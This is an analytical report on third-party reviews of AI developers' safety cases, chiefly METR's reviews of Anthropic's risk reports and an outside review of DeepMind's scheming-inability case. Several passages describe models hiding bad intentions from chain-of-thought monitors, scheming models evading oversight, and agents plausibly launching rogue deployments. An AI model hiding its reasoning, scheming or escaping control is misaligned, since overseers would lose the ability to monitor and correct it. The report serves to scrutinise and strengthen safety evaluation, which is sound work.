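Some critics object to basing policy on evaluations, whoever pays for them. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators have the burden of proof backwards, because developers may carry on until someone else shows that a particular system is dangerous. A law could put the burden on developers instead, but someone would still have to judge their evidence. Who pays the evaluator would then matter more than it does today, because a developer that needed a favourable report to release a model would have a strong reason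 to look for an evaluator who would write one.

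## Outside reviews of developers' written safety arguments

Some outside evaluators judge a safety claim by reading the developer's written argument rather than testing the model. They check whether each step follows from the evidence and ask for anything that seems to be missing. This costs less than a programme of tests, and it suits claims that no single test could settle, such as a rating of "very low" risk. A reviewer may believe the developer's conclusion but find the argument for it weak. Readers who see only a headline about the review will usually miss this distinction.

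### METR on Anthropic's case about automated research

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research as "very low". For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which came out in May, the nonprofit split Anthropic's argument into separate claims and asked three questions about each:

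- **Adequacy of information:** has Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, or could it easily clear up an ambiguity by sharing more?
- **Analytical rigour:** does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic only as confident as the evidence justifies?
- **Agreement:** does METR believe the claim, whether because of Anthropic's evidence or because of evidence from elsewhere?

METR also grades each problem it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue would probably lead METR to reject the main conclusion. METR found no critical issues in this case. The grades below come from an updated version of the review, which assumes that Anthropic would correct one error in how it presented the evidence.

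| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
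| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its reports will need to cover more | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR agreed with the first and third claims but was unsure about the second, which Anthropic needs to connect them. Anthropic needed to rule out more than full automation, because a model might speed up AI research dramatically without automating all of it. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, and people only chose the overall direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

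Anthropic also treated its models' ability to do AI research as an early sign of what they could do in other sciences, because it understands that field best. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it, perhaps one that compared models with human experts in several fields. A model might conceivably become dangerous in chemistry before it could replace an AI researcher. METR lacks expertise in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, so it did not investigate this in depth.

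### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic based its rating mainly on its survey of 16 technical staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven people picked the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

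One of the five never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Even if so, the person's view on the question is unknown. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent and one gave no direct answer.

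The "under 50 per cent" option is a bigger problem than the miscount, because sixteen people who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 1 per cent. Only the second group's opinion would support a rating of "very low". METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any percentage.

Contacting only the five could also have biased the result. If two of the eleven who chose the lowest answer had also misunderstood the question, and would otherwise have given a more worrying answer, Anthropic would have corrected only the mistakes that made the model look dangerous. Employees may also find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. METR rated this a minor issue. It saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it had only summaries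 of the conversations.

The survey's wording may also have influenced employees, because they could easily tell which answer the company expected. The title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's next, stricter safety level, and according to the introduction, the answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

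The sample of 16 is also small. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5 per cent of the time. But a larger survey would not necessarily be more accurate. METR's experiments on how much AI speeds up programmers have led it to doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, especially when they have spent little time with the model. METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, report how long respondents had used the model, and track other signs of faster progress, such as spending on research and the efficiency of training methods.

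### Why METR still accepted the rating

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic also sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how its staff used the model, which METR found helpful, but it still needed the evidence from outside Anthropic.

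This was a reasonable way to decide what to believe in May, because a model that could automate a whole science would be hard to overlook once so many people were using it. But the months of public use came after the release, so they could not have helped anyone decide whether releasing the model was safe. If the model had been dangerous, people might have found out through that use.

The way METR grades issues can hide weaknesses in Anthropic's argument. METR calls an issue critical only if it leads METR to disagree with the main conclusion, so once METR had its own reasons to accept that conclusion, hardly any flaw in the argument could count as critical. METR acknowledges that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not satisfied it. METR's grades for rigour are therefore a better guide to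 how far to trust Anthropic's next argument than its agreement with the conclusions.

The review also took more than seven weeks. METR started on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and delivered its final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February report nor the review covered. METR later examined the same section of Anthropic's August report with much greater access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but said that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

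METR published two versions of the May review. In the first, which it recommends, METR judged the report as it had received it. In the second, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the description of the survey and add the word "modest" to its account of the improved tools. Publishing both was useful because readers can see which problems Anthropic agreed to fix only after an outsider pointed them out.

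### Earlier and later reviews of sabotage and misalignment

METR had reviewed one of Anthropic's safety arguments before. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Their main reasons were that Claude Opus 4, the model they focused on, was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

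In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers agreed with 14 of the 16 claims they graded and mostly agreed with the other two. They also thought Anthropic's evidence was strong enough to support its main conclusion. The following year, they would not say the same about automated research.

METR's main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Models like Opus 4 write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people can monitor them partly by reading it. But a model could act on a bad goal by something like instinct, without writing the goal down. If a developer penalises a model during training for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway.

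METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including several about training that puts pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic first replied that its training had applied a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic seems to have been mistaken about its own training, and there is no sign that anyone tried to mislead METR. A reviewer with only the public report could not have discovered the mistake.

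METR had few ways to catch a deliberate lie, so a company determined to deceive it could probably have done so. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist and compare what they said. It had interviewed only one by publication, and that employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into training Opus 4 than its predecessor.

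An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant. Between the two versions, Anthropic fixed some of the problems and METR added other issues to the review, so the difference does not show exactly how many Anthropic fixed. Anthropic (2025) confirms in the report that it made edits in response to its reviewers. The edits improved the report but made it a worse guide to Anthropic's judgement, since readers see a better argument than the company produced on its own.

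An internal team at Anthropic also reviewed the 2025 report. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman said that both sets of reviewers disputed some points but agreed with the conclusion. He described METR as having no financial relationship with the company, which is accurate unless METR's free use of Anthropic's models counts as one.

METR was less satisfied with the next sabotage report, on Opus 4.6. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It accepted Anthropic's rating but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught, and suspected there was more. METR was more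 confident in the rating because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

The most recent of these reviews was much smaller. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight", and they based it only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says it made only minor changes after hearing from the company and kept its conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

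The structure of that section shows why the methodology matters. One of its eight main claims is that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, two of which conclude only that such a problem is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each claim alone would cut the odds of a hidden problem to a quarter of their starting value. If the four were independent, together they would cut the odds to 1/256. If they all depended on the same thing, such as the model not recognising tests, they might cut the odds only to a quarter. Two of the four draw on experience with earlier models and on the latest tests. If the same kind of test cleared the earlier models, those two are not fully independent.

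| Anthropic document | What METR saw beyond the public version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, calls with staff | Agreed with the conclusion and found the evidence adequate |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Agreed with the conclusion but found several supporting claims weak |
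| Automated research, February 2026 | Supplementary document, survey questions, correspondence | Agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate |
| Misalignment section, August 2026 | Internal version of the report | Agreed that the risk was low but questioned the methodology |

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all four reviews. In the first three, its agreement depended partly on the model's limited abilities or on an uneventful period of public use. The argument from limited abilities will weaken as models improve. The reviews' criticisms are probably more informative than the agreement, because METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation and had little to gain by inventing faults.

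### Six outsiders and DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind has argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm through scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of that safety case by six people from universities and nonprofits. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work in total. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but they otherwise worked without the company's help.

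The six reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that grew out of safety engineering in other industries. Reviewers using it break a safety case down into claims, the arguments that connect them and the evidence supporting them, then look for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn a step. They should be confident in the case only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The six first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns, so that no one's first impression would influence the others. They then worked out what the case was supposed to cover, imagined ways the model could do severe harm, and built counterarguments from the most promising ideas.

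DeepMind's argument has a simple form:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or lacks sufficient situational awareness.
3. So it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if the first two statements are true. With this approach, DeepMind also avoided the harder job of proving that the model has no bad goals. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly and for releasing its tests, but they found serious problems with the first step and the terms.

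DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. Elsewhere it has described severe harm as incidents consequential enough to "significantly harm humanity", and has said that society, not DeepMind, should decide what counts. DeepMind could have chosen a figure for the purposes of the argument and still reasonably held that a company should not decide alone how much harm is acceptable. Without a figure, nobody can say what would prove the claim false. The reviewers had to set their own standard: a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

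The reviewers also could not tell exactly what the safety case covered. It was unclear whether "model" meant only the language model or also its tools and long-term memory, and whether the case included harm from mistakes, or from a person misusing a model that was also scheming. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom work on Android, Gmail and Search. The risk would be very different for these two groups. DeepMind also gave no test for when the safety case would expire, although developers want their models to become more aware of their situation because that makes them more useful.

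DeepMind supported its requirement of expert stealth by claiming that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary controls and into an important system without any stealth.

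CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's argument is about a model that intends harm. A deliberate saboteur might behave suspiciously beforehand in ways that a careless engineer would not. But a hostile model could make the same kind of change on purpose, and it might have to get past only one review rather than stay hidden for months. The CrowdStrike case is enough to show that DeepMind's claim about human oversight is false as stated, though a narrower version might be true.

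The reviewers also found little evidence for that claim. DeepMind described its support as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat model or worked examples. They found only a short paragraph saying that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, which they called an intuitive analogy. DeepMind cited expert consensus and two papers for the claim that a dangerous model needs basic situational awareness. The reviewers thought these showed at most that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

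Some of the reviewers' other criticisms may be too demanding. They faulted DeepMind for not supplying hazard analyses and other documents that engineers normally prepare for safety-critical systems, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had such documents but kept them private. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in its release decision or had meant it only as research. If it was only research, it did not need all the documents required to certify an aircraft. The reviewers also listed many departures from the standard format for safety cases, including the either-or in the second step, but these do not necessarily make the argument unsound.

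Two of the reviewers tried to calculate how strongly each test result supported DeepMind's claims, using a branch of probability called confirmation theory. They said the exercise helped them think, but the results were not directly useful.

The six reviewers found a false premise and several missing definitions with almost no help from Anthropic, so a university or regulator could do similar work on any safety case a developer publishes. The reviewers were less able to find factual errors. Only someone who could question Anthropic would have learned about the missing survey answer or the pressure on the chain of thought.

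### What OpenAI's safety framework commits it to

Reviewers can also read a company's safety framework to find out what it requires the company to do. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI's April 2025 framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used a method from design research for classifying how strongly an object steers people's behaviour. For example, a sign asking drivers to slow down is a request, and a locked gate is a refusal. They checked whether each provision in the framework allowed, encouraged, requested or demanded a safety measure, and from whom.

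Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework contains many requests and no demands. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of the company's own leaders, recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, appoints its members, controls the resources for carrying out the framework, and can approve or reject the group's recommendations. Under the framework, leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". A committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, but Coggins and colleagues count this too as a request, because nothing in the framework forces the committee to act. The chief executive could therefore release a model against the group's advice without breaking the framework.

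The finding that the framework "demands" nothing is of limited use for comparing companies, because no company's rules could pass that test, however strict, unless a law or contract backed them up. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is materially just a PDF file, and the same is true of every voluntary policy. The power to override safety advice is a better basis for comparison, since a developer could remove it without waiting for a new law.

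They also compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk from MIT researchers. OpenAI prioritizes testing for three dangers: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. By their count, this leaves 21 of the 24 categories without priority for testing, although the framework calls for some research on three of those 21. This criticism is only partly fair, because OpenAI describes the framework as one part of a larger "safety stack", not as covering all the harm its models might do. OpenAI says it chose risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Other risks on the MIT list, such as discrimination and environmental damage, may call for different policies.

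Coggins and colleagues also seem to overstate their finding that OpenAI's framework now *encourages* the release of models with medium abilities. The earlier version rated dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI dropped the lowest two ratings in 2025 because, it said, they had played no part in how it carried out the policy. Coggins and colleagues themselves note that OpenAI had already released its o1 model with a medium rating for chemical and biological harm. On their own scale, "allows" would be a better description, because removing a rating that had triggered no safeguards does not give the company a new reason to release anything.

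### A campaign group's grades for nine companies

For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven AI and governance experts graded nine companies on their safety practices. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities, protection for whistleblowers and public positions on regulation. The evidence came from published documents and test results, and from companies' answers to a questionnaire. The experts graded each company in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing, and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

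| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for risk assessment | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

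The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more evidence to reward, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai finished only a hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so its decision to answer could easily explain why it ranked higher.

Readers can also misunderstand what a grade measures. The institute praised Anthropic for its "solid evaluations" of whether models can do research on their own. Less than a month before the institute stopped collecting evidence, METR had found Anthropic's published evidence on automated research inadequate. Both judgements could be reasonable, because the index compares what companies do, and Anthropic had tested more thoroughly than most, while METR asked whether the results supported a particular conclusion. A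 regulator deciding whether to believe that conclusion would need a review like METR's, though an investor comparing companies might get more from the index.

The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential and publishes only averages, so a C could mean that all seven thought a company mediocre, or that some admired it and others thought it reckless. Comparisons with the previous edition are also difficult because the institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and a reader can't tell from the overall grade how much of the drop came from worse conduct and how much from the new indicators.

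The institute calls itself an independent nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, but it also campaigns on the issues it is grading. It picks the indicators, and companies get credit on one of them for endorsing an October 2025 statement that the institute organised, which called for a ban on superintelligence. Another indicator covers companies' engagement with AI safety regulation. At least one member of the panel also leads a campaign group. A company that sincerely opposed a ban would lose credit for saying so, even if its models were safe.

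A group that wants stricter rules gains from showing that the whole industry is failing, but it has less obvious reason to rank OpenAI above Google DeepMind. Its interest therefore gives more reason to doubt how harsh the grades are than to doubt the order of the companies. The experts, most of them academics, also have their own reputations to protect.

Some of the institute's findings can be checked without relying on anyone's grades. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models come close to certain dangers. Anyone can verify this by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies. According to Mowshowitz, when another critic, Nathan Calvin, raised Anthropic's change, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility, which also confirmed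 that the promise had changed.

The index also recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, a power that Coggins and colleagues had criticised the year before. The institute publishes the experts' grades alongside the evidence it gave them, so readers who distrust a campaign group's marks can judge the evidence themselves.

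## Assessments by outsiders working inside the companies

METR could not have learned that Anthropic had misjudged its own training without questioning the company. An embedded evaluator can also read the company's records directly. But companies that open their records want some control over what the evaluator publishes, so the public may be unable to check the evaluator's verdict, even though it rests on better evidence.

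### The publication veto

METR's early agreements with Anthropic allowed the company to block publication of METR's reviews. Anthropic still had that right over METR's short review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August 2026 report. It allowed that review and METR's earlier ones to be published, but outsiders would not know about a review it had blocked.

When a company can veto a single METR review, a published favourable verdict is still just as strong as evidence, provided METR would have written the same words without the veto. The veto does more harm when reviews are unfavourable, because readers cannot tell a blocked review from one that METR never did. A reviewer who knows about the veto also has a reason to soften a harsh draft so that at least part of it is published.

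Redactions raised a similar problem. For the 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its sabotage report, so METR could see what the public could not. When METR reviewed the February 2026 case about automated research, it tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) acknowledges that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

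### Four companies that could leave without notice

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies took part in a pilot between 16 February and 16 March, but none had the right to approve the assessment.

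Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. It also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. METR based the public report on this material. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits after hearing from them.

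METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop. A company would be very unlikely to choose to publish that about itself, so the process allowed unwelcome findings to be published.

It also let a company withdraw for any reason, without any announcement, until the company had approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then left after reading a harsh private report, the public would have seen the same four names. The companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave, so an assessment that lets them leave unannounced can make an industry look safer than it is. The damage here was probably limited, because the four that stayed included the leading American developers.

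METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies also removed a number of interesting supporting details that METR did not flag because they did not meet this standard.

METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and it wrote that this had influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason. It was also slow to contest redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main question.

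METR had a reason to settle doubtful cases in the companies' favour, although an evaluator with no ties to them might also have dropped a weak and marginal claim. Readers cannot tell how many doubtful cases there were, so they should not be much reassured by what METR did not criticise.

### Six desks at Anthropic

A METR researcher had spent weeks working inside Anthropic by the time of METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting access. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive it.

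METR's team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic gave them company equipment and a place to work. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. It can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, though.

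Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help people with bad intentions and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. This describes the problem fairly, but its examples of commercially sensitive material are information about computing and training, which an evaluator needs to judge how fast a company's models are improving. A company allowed to redact only sensitive material could therefore still withhold the most important evidence.

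Some older terms remained alongside the new ones. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for its system card in September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final wording.

| Work by METR | What METR could see | Who controlled the text |
|---|---|---|
| Early reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Unredacted or supplementary material, and answers to questions | Anthropic could block publication |
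| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Four companies' internal models and private information | Companies approved private facts and could leave silently, but could not block the report |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days with the model | Anthropic could edit, and METR signed off |
| Assessment of Anthropic's pace, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could say so |
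| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |

### METR's eleven weeks on Anthropic's pace of progress

The most important result of this deeper access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any change came from AI helping with the research.

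METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so most of the work came before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly six person-months. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied records of test scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and AI use within the company. Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model. As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

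Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked nor got to try the unreleased models itself, so it was judging Anthropic's records of them. Errors in those records could have caused errors in its conclusions.

Most of the team concluded that, on tasks with a clear definition of success, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

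The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
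| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes every developer's models | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would have made nearly two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

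METR offered two explanations for the figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Only the first would make the estimate of 1.9 too high. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. Its models now score so well on many benchmarks that those tests can no longer measure further improvement properly.

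Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the model Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting change in the rate more plausible. Even an independent reviewer could not have made this comparison with an ordinary customer account.

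METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that AI had led people to try many more ideas, because they used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

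If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the company would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Both inputs are uncertain, but the result matters for judging what Anthropic had told the public in August.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought it would have been more informative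 to describe this as roughly two than as less than two.

A gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. But under Anthropic's safety framework, progress counts as dramatically accelerated at two, so readers would naturally take "not yet" to mean that the company was still some way below that figure. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out its view that the true figure might well be two or higher.

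Anthropic has a partial defence, because the two figures measure different things. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August figure compared its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR's November figure compares the current pace with the past, when Anthropic also had fewer staff. With AI's own contribution at about 1.7, "not yet by a factor of 2" could have been true even though METR estimated that the overall pace had doubled, but this doesn't excuse Anthropic for leaving out the doubt.

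The review in which METR judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold came out on the same day as this assessment. Readers of the public report could not tell how close the company thought it was. They learned this about three months later, because an outsider had read both versions.

METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted text, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She concluded from METR's published findings and Anthropic's framework that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

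### Believing a conclusion without its evidence

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". The redacted material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of its forecasts and of possible bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

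Readers have to rely on METR's word for the redacted part. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader who has seen only the published scores thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the pace has roughly doubled. If METR would reach that conclusion in 80 per cent of cases where it was true and 20 per cent where it was false, its verdict should raise the reader's belief to 80 per cent. But if the company could mislead METR by choosing what to show, so that METR would reach the same conclusion in half of the false cases, the verdict should raise the belief to only about 62 per cent. The redactions remove much of what a reader would use to decide which rates are closer to the truth, though they do not change what METR knew.

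It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company invited METR in as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Fast progress might attract investors, but it might also attract regulators, and it was awkward for Amodei, who was urging the whole industry to slow down during the same weeks. So readers can't simply treat the finding as an admission against the company's interest.

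METR's own expectations are more helpful. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who change their minds after seeing private evidence were probably persuaded by it, but they may have given it too much weight, particularly as METR says that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

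Outsiders can also ask whether the published numbers fit together. Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through more training computing and through better methods. If computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter about equally:

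rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

If computing power stays fixed, researchers need four to nine times the labour to improve methods two to three times as fast. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times the labour. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average.

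This agreement is weaker support than it looks. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and a different assumption about computing would change it a lot. Staff answered the polls by clicking on emojis, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. It had similar doubts about the survey of 16 employees.

A reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic has very probably sped up, that AI is probably a large part of the reason, and that "twice" is a good central guess. The published analysis supports the first conclusion fairly well on its own, but the other two depend more on trusting METR. A reader who doesn't trust METR at all is left with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, which is wide but doesn't favour "no change".

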